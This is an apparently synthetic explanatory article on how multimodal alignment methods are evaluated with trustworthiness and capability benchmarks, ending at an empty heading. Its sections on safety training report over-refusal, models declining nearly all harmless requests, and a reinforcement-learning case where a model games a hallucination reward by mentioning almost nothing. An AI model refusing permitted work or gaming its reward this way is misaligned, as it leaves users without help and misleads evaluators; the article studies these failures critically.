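# Trustworthiness and General Capability Scores in the Evaluation of Multimodal Alignment Methods

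## Multimodal models, alignment training and the two kinds of benchmark

A multimodal language model takes text together with images, and sometimes video or audio, and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts. The models sometimes state things the image does not support, which researchers call hallucination, or comply with requests they should decline. An alignment method is any training step, or any procedure run while the model answers, that aims to make the answers more truthful, safer or closer to what people prefer.

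Researchers who propose an alignment method usually test the model on two kinds of benchmark, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One kind tests for unwanted behaviour and produces trustworthiness scores. These measure how often the model hallucinates and, when trustworthiness is defined broadly, also its safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. The other kind tests perception, knowledge and reasoning, and produces general capability scores.

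### The parts of a multimodal model

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe a design with three components: a visual encoder, a language model and a network that connects them. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, built LLaVA-RLHF, a model of this type whose parts are typical of the open models in this literature. The encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, which was pretrained to match images with captions. It cuts the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each square into a list of numbers, so an image of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 24 × 24 = 576 lists. The connector is a single linear layer, in effect one matrix multiplication, that converts each list into the format the language model uses internally for words. The language model, Vicuna, has 7 or 13 billion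 parameters and processes the converted image and the user's question as one sequence.

The language model generates its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities, and a decoding rule picks the next token, which is added to the input for the next step. The model can therefore produce a fluent sentence by following common word patterns, even where the image doesn't support it. Li and colleagues found signs of this in models tuned on Microsoft COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. Roughly half of the objects that the models invented were among the ten most frequent in that collection.

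### Training, from captions to preferences

The encoder and the language model are first trained separately, on images and on text respectively. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, a survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), divides the training that follows into three stages. Pre-training fits the visual features to the language model, mostly using pairs of images and captions. Supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, teaches the model to answer questions by having it imitate sample dialogues. Preference alignment then adjusts the model using pairs of answers, one better than the other. Here, "alignment" always refers to behaviour, although some papers use the word for fitting image features to text during pre-training.

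A model trained to imitate sample answers can learn to describe images incorrectly, which the preference stage is meant to correct. The original LLaVA model learned from about 150,000 dialogues that GPT-4 wrote from captions and object positions, without access to the images, and some of those dialogues misdescribe them. According to Sun and colleagues, models also learn to assert details they cannot detect, because whoever writes a sample answer does not know what the model can detect in the image.

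The preference pairs come from several sources. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons from crowdworkers for about $3,000. They told the workers to prefer the answer with less hallucination, and to consider helpfulness only when neither answer hallucinated. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, instead asked annotators to correct the false passages in an answer, then paired the original with the corrected version; 1,400 prompts were enough. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced the annotators with an open model. It checks each claim in an answer as a yes/no question, and the answer with fewer rejected claims is preferred.

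The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a separate reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score, then train the multimodal model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without the reward model. It rests on an identity: for the model $\pi_*$ that best balances reward against drift, the reward of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ equals

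$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. What remains is a loss that needs only probabilities the models already compute. With the image written separately as $I$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid I,x)}\right)\right].$$

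The symbols have these meanings:

- $I$ is the image and $x$ the question or instruction.
- $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$: the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the base model, that is, the model as it stood before alignment.
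- $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how far the model may move from the reference. *RLAIF-V* uses 0.1.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data.

Before the first training step, the two models assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5\approx 0.69$. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. With $\beta=0.1$, the bracket holds $0.1\times 5=0.5$, and the loss drops to about 0.47. It would drop to the same value if the log-probability of the preferred answer had fallen by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 6. DPO thus controls the gap between the two answers, and the preferred answer can become less likely during training. Some variants add a term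 to discourage this. Others change the weighting. *RLHF-V*, for example, multiplies the contribution of the corrected passages by a factor above 1, whereas plain DPO weights every token of an answer equally.

### Methods that act while the model answers

An inference-time method leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters how it chooses tokens. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, distinguish three families. Contrastive decoding runs the model a second time under altered conditions, for instance with a distorted image, and favours tokens whose probability depends on the real image. Attention calibration changes how strongly the model attends to different parts of its input, and hidden-state modification edits the intermediate values inside the network.

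ReWEIGH, a method by Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026), in *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, shows how small such an intervention can be. The method reads from the model's internal state which words each position in the image favours and condenses this into one figure of visual evidence per word. It compares that figure with the word's typical value over 500 unlabelled photographs. At each step it then replaces the logit $z(v)$ of a candidate word $v$ by

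$$z'(v)=z(v)-m\,s(v),$$

where $s(v)$ runs from 0, for evidence at or above the typical level, to 1, for evidence far below it, and $m$ is the largest penalty the method allows. For the model LLaVA-1.5 the value of $m$ is 1.1. A full penalty therefore multiplies the word's probability, relative to words without a penalty, by $e^{-1.1}$, or about one third.

Such methods need no preference data, but some of them are slow. In tests by Jeong and colleagues, their own method took 1.33% more time per token than ordinary decoding. VCD, a contrastive method, took about twice as long as ordinary decoding, and OPERA, which follows five candidate continuations at once, took seven to twelve times as long. Another inference-time option is best-of-N selection, in which the model writes many answers and a scoring rule keeps one. *RLAIF-V* does this with 32 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model and scores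 them with the DPO-trained model's own reward.

### Counting hallucinations in free text

The oldest measure in regular use is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It has a sentence-level and an object-level form:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}},\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}.$$

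Lower is better for both. The scorer counts only the 80 COCO objects. It uses a list of synonyms that maps "player" to "person" and a rule that keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if either the COCO labels or the human reference captions include it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone caused correct mentions to be counted as hallucinations.

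Neither form registers what a caption leaves out. Researchers therefore often add object recall, as *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) does:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{annotated objects that the caption mentions}}{\text{all annotated objects}}.$$

One caption in the 2018 paper reads "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photograph contains no bench. The scorer finds three objects (person, cell phone, bench), one of them hallucinated, so $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ is 1/3, or 0.33. For this caption alone, $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ is 1. To illustrate recall, suppose the annotations list a person, a cell phone, a handbag and a car. The caption mentions two of the four, so recall is 0.5. Removing "while sitting on a bench" would reduce both CHAIR scores to 0 and leave recall at 0.5. Shortening the caption to "A woman" would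 also reduce both CHAIR scores to 0, but recall would fall to 0.25.

Jeong and colleagues combine the two quantities into $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$, where $R$ is recall and the precision $P$ is $1-\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$, the share of mentioned objects that are in the image. The full caption scores 0.57, the shortened one 0.67 and "A woman" 0.40, an order that most readers would probably accept.

CHAIR scores depend heavily on caption length, so they are hard to interpret without the prompt and the length of the captions. Li and colleagues gave the same models two nearly equivalent instructions, asking for a "short caption" or a "brief description". With the second, LLaVA's captions grew from 64 to 91 words on average, and the share containing a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. InstructBLIP wrote about eight words either way, and its share stayed below 4%.

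Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, built a benchmark with its own photographs, 1,004 of them, and labels that extend to background objects such as floors and carpets. The instruction is always "Describe this image." For each response the scorer takes the set $R$ of objects mentioned and the set $A$ of objects annotated, and computes

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}=1-\frac{|R\cap A|}{|R|},\qquad \mathrm{Cover}=\frac{|R\cap A|}{|A|}.$$

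Cover is AMBER's counterpart of recall. A third figure, Hal, is the share of responses whose CHAIR is above zero. CHAIR and Hal can rank models differently. In the original tests, GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6 against 5.5) but a higher Hal (30.7 against 23.6), because it mentioned more objects per image and so had more chances to make at least one error. CHAIR scores on AMBER are also not comparable with those on COCO. Jeong and colleagues report 15.6 on COCO and 3.7 on AMBER for the same unmodified LLaVA-1.5, under different instructions and length limits.

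Object HalBench applies the same idea to detailed descriptions of COCO images. *RLHF-V* established the version now common in alignment papers, which uses eight differently worded instructions to make the result more stable. The response-level rate is the share of responses that contain any hallucinated object, and the mention-level rate is the share of object mentions that are hallucinated. These correspond to the two forms of CHAIR.

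These three scorers compare words with a list of objects, so they miss a wrong colour, a wrong count or a misread sign in a description. Sun and colleagues introduced MMHal-Bench, which covers such errors with 96 open-ended questions in eight categories, including counting, spatial relations and absent objects. They selected questions on which an early 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated. A language model, called the judge model, gives each answer a single score from 0 to 6 for truthfulness and informativeness. Answers scoring below 3 count as hallucinated, and papers report the mean score and the percentage of answers below 3.

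The original judge was a GPT-4 that could not see the image and worked from object names and a human reference answer. Sun and colleagues found that it agreed with people 94% of the time on whether answers from two models contained hallucination. *RLHF-V*, however, replaced the judge's hallucination verdicts with human ones because the text annotations were too incomplete. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports that manual checks of wins and losses disagreed with the judge in about 20% of cases, with errors in both directions, and it switched to a judge that also receives the image. The 94% figure comes from comparisons between two 2023 models, so the later checks are better evidence of how the judge handles answers from aligned models.

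### Yes/no questions, attacks and refusals

Every question in POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation of Li and colleagues, has the form "Is there a chair in the image?", so scoring requires neither object parsing nor judges. The correct answer is no for half of the questions. The absent objects come from three sampling schemes: random objects, objects frequent in the whole collection, and "adversarial" objects that usually appear together with the objects in the image. The full version has six questions per image under each scheme, with 500 images from each of three collections, for a total of 27,000 questions (*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*, 2025).

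POPE results are usually reported as F1, with "yes" as the positive class. Precision is then the share of the model's yes answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects for which it answers yes. A program that always answers yes has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%. Some early models scored close to this. mPLUG-Owl answered yes to 96% of the random-scheme questions and had an F1 of 68.1%, with an accuracy of 53.3%.

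AMBER also has a yes/no part, with 14,216 questions about existence, attributes and relations, and it computes F1 with "no" as the positive class. The same mPLUG-Owl scored 17.2 on AMBER's existence questions. Two F1 scores for nearly the same task can therefore differ by fifty points because of which answer counts as positive. AMBER's overall score is the average of $100-\mathrm{CHAIR}$ from the descriptions and F1 from the questions. POPE's labels, which derive from COCO, also contain errors.

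Safety tests count something else. An attack test confronts the model with prompts that try to obtain a prohibited answer, and the result is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{attack prompts that obtain a prohibited answer}}{\text{all attack prompts}}.$$

The refusal rate is the share of requests in a set that the model declines. A high rate is desirable when the requests are harmful but indicates over-refusal when they are harmless. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assembles a safety benchmark from existing sets on privacy, adversarial attacks, jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) and harmful content. MOSSBench, which the 2025 survey lists alongside such collections, tests instead for oversensitivity. Papers may use human readers, a list of phrases or a judge model to identify refusals and prohibited answers, and rates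 based on different criteria do not measure the same quantity.

### Measures of general capability

MME consists of yes/no questions in 14 subtasks, from counting and colour to translation and simple code. Each image comes with one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. On each subtask, a model can earn up to 100 points for the share of questions it answers correctly and up to 100 more for the share of images on which it answers both questions correctly. The maximum score is 2,000 for the ten perception subtasks and 800 for the four cognition subtasks, so papers report totals such as "1,500" rather than percentages. Some papers, such as *Generate, but Verify* (2025), also use four subtasks (existence, count, position and colour) separately as a hallucination test.

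MMBench contains 2,974 multiple-choice questions on 20 abilities. Its stricter mode, CircularEval, repeats each question with the options in rotated order and gives credit only if the model answers correctly every time. This removes most of the benefit of guessing or favoring one option letter, such as A. When the model's reply does not give a clear choice, ChatGPT matches it to an option.

MMStar is a smaller, more selective set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions from six earlier benchmarks. It excludes questions that a model could answer from the text alone or with a shallow visual shortcut. The questions cover coarse and fine-grained perception, reasoning about individual objects, logic, science and mathematics. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The filter makes MMStar useful for judging alignment methods, because a model that has stopped using the image cannot make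 up for it with general knowledge.

Two more benchmarks require written answers. MM-Vet has 218 questions on 200 images that combine skills such as recognition, reading text, spatial reasoning and arithmetic. A judge model compares each answer with a reference and scores it from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and the final score is the mean times 100. LLaVA-Bench covers conversation, detailed description and complex reasoning. GPT-4 rates the model's answer and a reference answer from a text-only GPT-4, and the score is the model's rating as a percentage of the reference's. The score can exceed 100. LLaVA-RLHF with 7 billion parameters reached 109.5 on the reasoning questions, so GPT-4 rated its answers above the references on average. That result reflects the judge's preferences as well as the model's reasoning.

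### Short answers and long ones

The form of the answer cuts across the division between trustworthiness and capability.

| Benchmark | Kind of score | What the model produces | What fixes the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, AMBER (questions) | trustworthiness | one word, yes or no | match with the label |
| MME | capability | one word, yes or no | match with the label |
| MMBench, MMStar | capability | one letter | match with the correct option |
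| CHAIR, Object HalBench, AMBER (descriptions) | trustworthiness | a description | objects mentioned against objects annotated |
| MMHal-Bench | trustworthiness | free text | judge model, or human readers |
| MM-Vet, LLaVA-Bench | capability | free text | judge model |
| Attack and refusal tests | trustworthiness | usually free text | phrase list, judge model or human readers |

An alignment method can change long answers and leave short ones untouched. With ReWEIGH, LLaVA-1.5's $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ fell from 15.6 to 12.7, while its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions stayed at 71.96%. Best-of-N selection has no alternatives to choose between when the answer is a single token. Sun and colleagues observed that a model's yes/no answers sometimes contradict its own detailed description of the same image, and *RLHF-V* left yes/no tests out of its evaluation for that reason. If a paper measures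 hallucination with long descriptions and capability with single-letter answers, an unchanged capability score may only show that the method does not affect single-letter answers.

### Which benchmarks still separate models

Most of these benchmarks date from 2023, and CHAIR comes from a time when captions were one sentence long and between 7% and 18% of them contained an invented object. Tests of whether a common object is present have the least room left for improvement. GPT-4V already had an F1 of 94.5 on AMBER's existence questions in 2023. A year later, *RLAIF-V* reduced the share of responses with hallucinations on Object HalBench to 4.5% for a 12-billion-parameter open model, and described common object hallucination as "mostly eliminated". POPE tests the same skill in an easier format, so current models are close to its ceiling too, and LLaVA-Bench scores above 100 no longer have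 a fixed reference point.

Tests with longer or more varied answers leave more room for improvement, at least for small models. In the August 2026 measurements of Jeong and colleagues, the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model, still had a hallucinated object in 31.6% of its long COCO captions and scored 56.7 on MM-Vet. In 2024, *RLAIF-V* reported MMStar scores of 33.3 for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters and 50.4 for GPT-4V, but these scores are too old to indicate how the strongest models of late 2026 perform. Alignment research has lagged behind the strongest models. In September 2026, Fazli and colleagues tested six methods on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, all open models with about 7 billion parameters from 2023 or early 2024. Even the old benchmarks still show differences on such models.

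## Why alignment papers report both kinds of score

Researchers report trustworthiness and capability together because either score can mislead when read alone. The argument has three premises:

1. A useless model can get a perfect trustworthiness score.
2. A model's capability scores can rise while it goes on inventing details or complying with harmful requests.
3. Alignment training changes weights that the model also uses for ordinary tasks.

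If these findings hold, a gain in one kind of score does not show that a method improved the model. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 4 to 34 billion parameters.

### The model that always refuses and the empty caption

A model that declines every request has an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible result, because no attack prompt obtains a prohibited answer. An empty caption likewise gets the best possible hallucination score, a $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ of 0, because it mentions no objects. $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ is 0/0 for this caption alone, but a scorer can total the mentions over a whole test set. A model that writes "A person" for one photograph of a person and leaves 99 other photographs undescribed then scores 0/1, or 0.

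Safety training can make a model handle harmful requests more safely but also refuse many more harmless ones. In *One Model, Two Modes*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on safety examples from VLGuard. Users can set this model to reason at length before it answers or to answer directly. The team counted a harmful request as handled safely only if both modes responded safely, and a harmless request as answered only if neither mode refused. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests handled safely from 62.2% to 93.2% on the easier of two attack sets, but lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 86.5% to 3.7%. The harmless requests came from MOSSBench and look suspicious, so the model would presumably refuse fewer everyday questions.

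The same model still averaged 69.0 on five capability benchmarks with reasoning and 70.6 without, down from 80.3 and 78.7. A model that refused everything would score close to zero on such benchmarks, but this model kept more than 85% of its capability score while refusing nearly every harmless request in MOSSBench.

In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on its own descriptions, penalising only the hallucination rate of each response. The rate fell to 4%, but the share of annotated objects that the model mentioned also fell sharply, bringing its descriptions close to an empty caption. This happened because the reward never penalises omissions, while each additional object the model mentions risks an error.

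The premise therefore holds, but it supports a narrower conclusion than papers often draw. An over-refusal test revealed the first model's failure, and a measure of object coverage revealed the second's. Both measure usefulness on the same kind of task as the trustworthiness score they accompany. A multiple-choice exam is a weaker check, because a model that writes almost nothing about a photograph may still pick the right answer.

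### Capable models that still invent and comply

*RLAIF-V* (Yu et al.) tested several existing models on MMStar and on MHumanEval, a set of 146 prompts for which people mark the hallucinations in each response.

| Model | MMStar score | Responses with a hallucination (MHumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 33.3 | 67.1% |
| OmniLMM, 12B | 39.7 | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | 51.6 | 53.4% |
| GPT-4V | 50.4 | 45.9% |

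Trustworthiness and general capability scores are related, since the weakest model hallucinates most, but a more capable model doesn't always hallucinate less. LLaVA-NeXT scores 12 points higher than OmniLMM on MMStar, yet it hallucinates in one more response out of 146. GPT-4V, a leading model of its time, still invented something in almost half of its responses.

These models differ in size and training data, so the cause is hard to isolate. Comparing a single model with reasoning on and off is cleaner because the weights are identical. In tests by Wang and colleagues, turning reasoning on raised average capability by 0.4 to 1.6 points across three unmodified models, but it also raised the attack success rate on the harder attack set by 14.3 to 21.8 percentage points. Someone who saw only the capability scores would turn reasoning on without knowing that it makes the model comply with harmful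 requests more often.

Sun and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about training data. When they added human-annotated questions and captions to the instruction data of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, its MMBench score rose from 38.7 to 52.1, but its MMHal-Bench score rose only from 1.55 to 1.76 on the six-point scale. They concluded that such data does little to improve scores on benchmarks of human preference. Their 13-billion-parameter results fit this conclusion less well, since the MMHal-Bench score rose from 1.11 to 2.43. But the smaller model gives the fairer comparison, because MMHal-Bench consists of questions that the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA had failed, which made that model's starting score artificially low.

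### Shared weights

A model uses the same weights to describe a photograph, refuse a request and answer an exam question, so training for one task can affect the others. The DPO loss covers only the preference pairs, so it doesn't reward the model for reading a chart correctly unless the pairs include charts. The drift penalty in RLHF protects other tasks only indirectly, because developers compute it on the training prompts. Many teams train only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to frozen weights, but these also act on every input.

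Some safety training does reduce a model's general capabilities broadly. *GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with two versions fine-tuned on VLGuard. Safety training after the usual instruction tuning lowered all six capability scores, including MME perception, which fell from 1,505.9 to 1,420.7. Mixing the safety data into instruction tuning raised MMBench from 64.6 to 68.0 but lowered MME cognition from 357.9 to 267.1.

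Other training leaves capability almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues' method, DuoAlign, combines safety data with visual mathematics problems and general instructions. Across three models and both modes, the average capability score stayed between 1.2 points below the base model's and 0.2 points above it. Shared weights are therefore a reason to check for damage, but they don't mean it will always occur.

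Inference-time alignment methods leave the model's weights unchanged, but they can still affect ordinary tasks because they act on the input or decoding, which those tasks also need. GuardAlign, for instance, uses CLIP to find parts of the image that resemble descriptions of unsafe content and blanks them out. It then places a safety instruction before the user's request and strengthens the model's attention to that instruction. Ordinary tasks could suffer if a blanked region contained the answer, but in the paper's tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, all six capability scores rose slightly.

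### LLaVA-RLHF and the alignment tax

The practice of reporting both kinds of score goes back to LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues described as the first multimodal model trained with RLHF. They used MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench as their main measures and added MMBench and POPE as capability tests. They compared the model with its own earlier version, after instruction tuning but before reinforcement learning.

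| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 52.1 | 51.4 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| POPE, F1 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 81.9 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 86.3 | 94.1 | 85.2 | 95.6 |
| MMHal-Bench, mean score | 1.76 | 2.05 | 2.43 | 2.53 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with hallucination | 67% | 68% | 55% | 57% |

The team compared the small losses at 7 billion parameters to the "alignment tax", the name earlier work on text-only models gave to capability lost through alignment. They inferred from the MMBench gain of nearly three points at 13 billion parameters that RLHF would not harm larger models.

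Two model sizes are weak evidence for that forecast, and the models also differed in image resolution (256 pixels against 336). The reinforcement learning stage included 12,000 multiple-choice questions, with a penalty for choosing the wrong option. MMBench uses the same format, so some of the gain may come from practice. An ablation that removed parts of the method also suggests this. Plain RLHF, without the penalty or the captions that helped the reward model check facts, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's MMBench score by 3.2 points to 48.9, while the full method lowered it by 0.7.

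The POPE losses also need careful interpretation. The 7-billion-parameter model's share of "yes" answers fell from 47.1% to 41.8%, which lowers an F1 score that treats "yes" as the positive class. Average accuracy over the three sampling schemes barely changed, from 83.1% to 82.9%.

The mean score on MMHal-Bench, a trustworthiness benchmark, improved, but the number of answers with hallucinations did not fall. Sun and colleagues warned that short or evasive answers can score well on this benchmark. They recommended using it together with LLaVA-Bench, where fuller answers score higher.

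### RLHF-V and the division into two panels

A few months later, Yu and colleagues made the division explicit in *RLHF-V*. They placed Object HalBench, MMHal-Bench and their own MHumanEval under trustworthiness, and LLaVA-Bench and VQAv2, a large set of short questions about photographs, under helpfulness. The helpfulness benchmarks were useful for assessing LRV, an earlier model whose developers limited the length of its responses. LRV hallucinated less than LLaVA-1.5 on Object HalBench (in 32.3% of responses, against 46.3%), but scored only 47.3 on LLaVA-Bench's detailed descriptions, against 75.5 for LLaVA-1.5.

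The base model for RLHF-V was Muffin, which has 13 billion parameters. Alignment reduced the share of responses with hallucinated objects on Object HalBench from 50.5% to 12.2%, and the share with any hallucination on MHumanEval from 74.7% to 55.5%. Yu and colleagues concluded that the method does not sacrifice helpfulness, but their LLaVA-Bench results are less clear. The conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, while detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6.

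The VQAv2 scores are weak evidence that preference training preserves helpfulness in general. The table has no VQAv2 score for Muffin, and the recipe includes fine-tuning on VQAv2 before preference training. The model scored 80.0 both before and after preference training, which shows only that this stage did not lower its performance on a task it had just been trained on.

In the same ablation, fine-tuning only on VQAv2, an ordinary training dataset, reduced the MHumanEval hallucination rate from 74.7% to 65.1%, half of the total improvement. Training for capability can therefore improve trustworthiness, and readers can't tell how much each stage contributed if a paper reports only the final model.

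### What later papers put on each side

Later papers kept the two panels but used different tests in them. *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed MFPO, a variant of DPO that also trains on pairs of original and distorted images. The table compares the tests used for MFPO with those used for five other methods.

| Method and year | Source | Trustworthiness tests | Capability or helpfulness tests |
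|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, 2023 | Yu and colleagues | Object HalBench, MMHal-Bench, MHumanEval | LLaVA-Bench, VQAv2 |
| RLAIF-V, 2024 | Yu and colleagues | Object HalBench, MMHal-Bench, MHumanEval, AMBER (questions), RefoMB (free-form answers) | MMStar |
| MFPO, 2024 | Jiang and colleagues | Object HalBench, MMHal-Bench, AMBER (descriptions) | LLaVA-Bench (conversation and description only) |
| GuardAlign, 2026 | Zhu and colleagues | Five sets of harmful or adversarial prompts, including SPA-VL and FigStep | MME, MMBench, ScienceQA, TextVQA, VQAv2, SPA-VL Help |
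| SCAPO, 2026 | Long and colleagues | COCO captions, AMBER (both parts), PhD, MMHal-Bench, FaithScore | MME, MMBench, MMMU, LLaVA-Bench, MM-Vet |
| DuoAlign, 2026 | Wang and colleagues | USB (harmful requests from 13 datasets), MOSSBench and MSSBench (over-refusal) | MathVista, MMMU, MM-Vet, MMBench, POPE |

The papers measure general capability with between one and six benchmarks, and the 2026 papers use more than the earlier ones. They add tests of mathematics (MathVista), many academic subjects (MMMU) and reading text in images (TextVQA). The answer format also varies. RLAIF-V's only capability benchmark is multiple choice, while MFPO's only one uses free-text answers graded by a judge model. Jiang and colleagues left out LLaVA-Bench's reasoning category, one of the two categories in which RLHF-V had lost points.

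The papers also differ in what they include under "trustworthiness". Four of the six test hallucination but not responses to harmful requests, and the other two do the reverse. DuoAlign counts POPE towards the capability average, as LLaVA-RLHF did, although most authors treat it as a hallucination test. Only the DuoAlign panel includes benchmarks built specifically to detect over-refusal.

### Is the capability table a formality?

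A sceptic could object that authors choose the capability benchmarks, and that many are short-answer tests, which the method was unlikely to affect. A finding of "no loss" would then have been predictable before testing.

Some results refute the strong version of this objection. In *GuardAlign*, the fine-tuned models' scores fell on the same benchmarks where GuardAlign's rose. In the small table by Jiang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 scored 53.4 on description, MFPO raised this to 60.0, and a rival trained on human preferences scored only 43.3. Even the VQAv2 score in *RLHF-V* dropped, from 80.0 to 77.1, when the team allowed random cropping of training images, which can remove an object that the text mentions.

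A weaker version of the objection still holds. Wang and colleagues tested two defences on Qwen3.5-4B that leave its weights unchanged. AdaShield adds a defensive prompt, and ETA evaluates safety before it intervenes.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Capability, with reasoning | Capability, without reasoning | Harmless requests answered in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 80.3 | 78.7 | 86.5% |
| With ETA | 79.8 | 78.2 | 84.8% |
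| With AdaShield | 79.9 | 78.0 | 20.8% |

The model's capability scores barely changed under either defence, ETA or AdaShield. These scores reflected ETA's effect accurately but were badly misleading about AdaShield, which made the model refuse most of the harmless requests.

A capability table that shows little change is more informative when it includes another method that loses points, because readers can then see that the benchmarks can detect damage. The table for SCAPO has only two rows, the base model and the aligned one. The aligned model matched or slightly exceeded the base model on six of the seven scores, and fell from 84.8 to 84.4 on the seventh, MMBench under CircularEval. Long and colleagues give no capability scores for the version that had learned to mention almost nothing, so it is unknown whether these benchmarks would have detected that problem.

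## How far the two kinds of score measure the same thing

If trustworthiness and capability scores always rose and fell together, papers would need to report only one. Whether they do depends on what "trustworthiness" includes, which researchers define both narrowly and broadly.

### Trustworthiness in the narrow and the broad sense

In the narrow sense, a model is trustworthy if it does not hallucinate. *RLHF-V* uses "trustworthy" in its full title, but its only tests of trustworthiness are for hallucination. Jiang and colleagues use the word in the same way. They found that LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with their method, MFPO, beat GPT-4V on five of eight hallucination measures, and concluded that a small model can equal or surpass much larger ones in trustworthiness.

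*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for trustworthiness in the broad sense. It has 32 tasks under five aspects, each with two parts.

| Aspect | Parts | Example of a task | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | inherent deficiency; misguided mistakes | answer questions about visual illusions | accuracy |
| Robustness | unusual inputs; adversarial attacks | describe an image that an attacker has subtly altered | accuracy, attack success rate |
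| Safety | toxicity; jailbreaking | respond to a jailbreak prompt typed inside an image | attack success rate, refusal rate |
| Fairness | stereotypes; bias and preference | judge professional competence from a photograph | p-value |
| Privacy | awareness; leakage | keep personal details from earlier in the conversation private | refusal rate, accuracy |

The p-value comes from a test of whether the model's judgements vary with attributes such as gender and age. A high value means the test found no clear link.

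The team adds images to some tasks that don't need them, to see whether they change the model's behaviour. With text alone, LLaVA-NeXT refused 51% of requests to reveal personal details from earlier in a conversation. The rate fell to about 26% with an irrelevant image and to 1.5% with a relevant one. A hallucination test or a visual exam would not detect this weakness.

Those privacy figures come from MultiTrust-X, the extended version of the benchmark. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied it to 30 models, up from the original 21, in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*. MultiTrust-X converts every measure to a scale from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the unweighted average of its ten parts. GPT-4V scores 78.28 and the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 48.45. MFPO's eight measures do not cover jailbreaking, bias or privacy, so beating GPT-4V on five of them does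 not show that the method closes this 30-point gap.

An overall score in the broad sense has its own weakness, because models with different faults can have nearly the same average. GLM-4v-9B and Qwen-VL-Plus score 63.90 and 63.51 overall, but GLM-4v-9B is far better at resisting adversarial attacks (70.85 against 36.64), while Qwen-VL-Plus is far better on bias and preference (82.95 against 37.78).

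### Benchmarks that change sides

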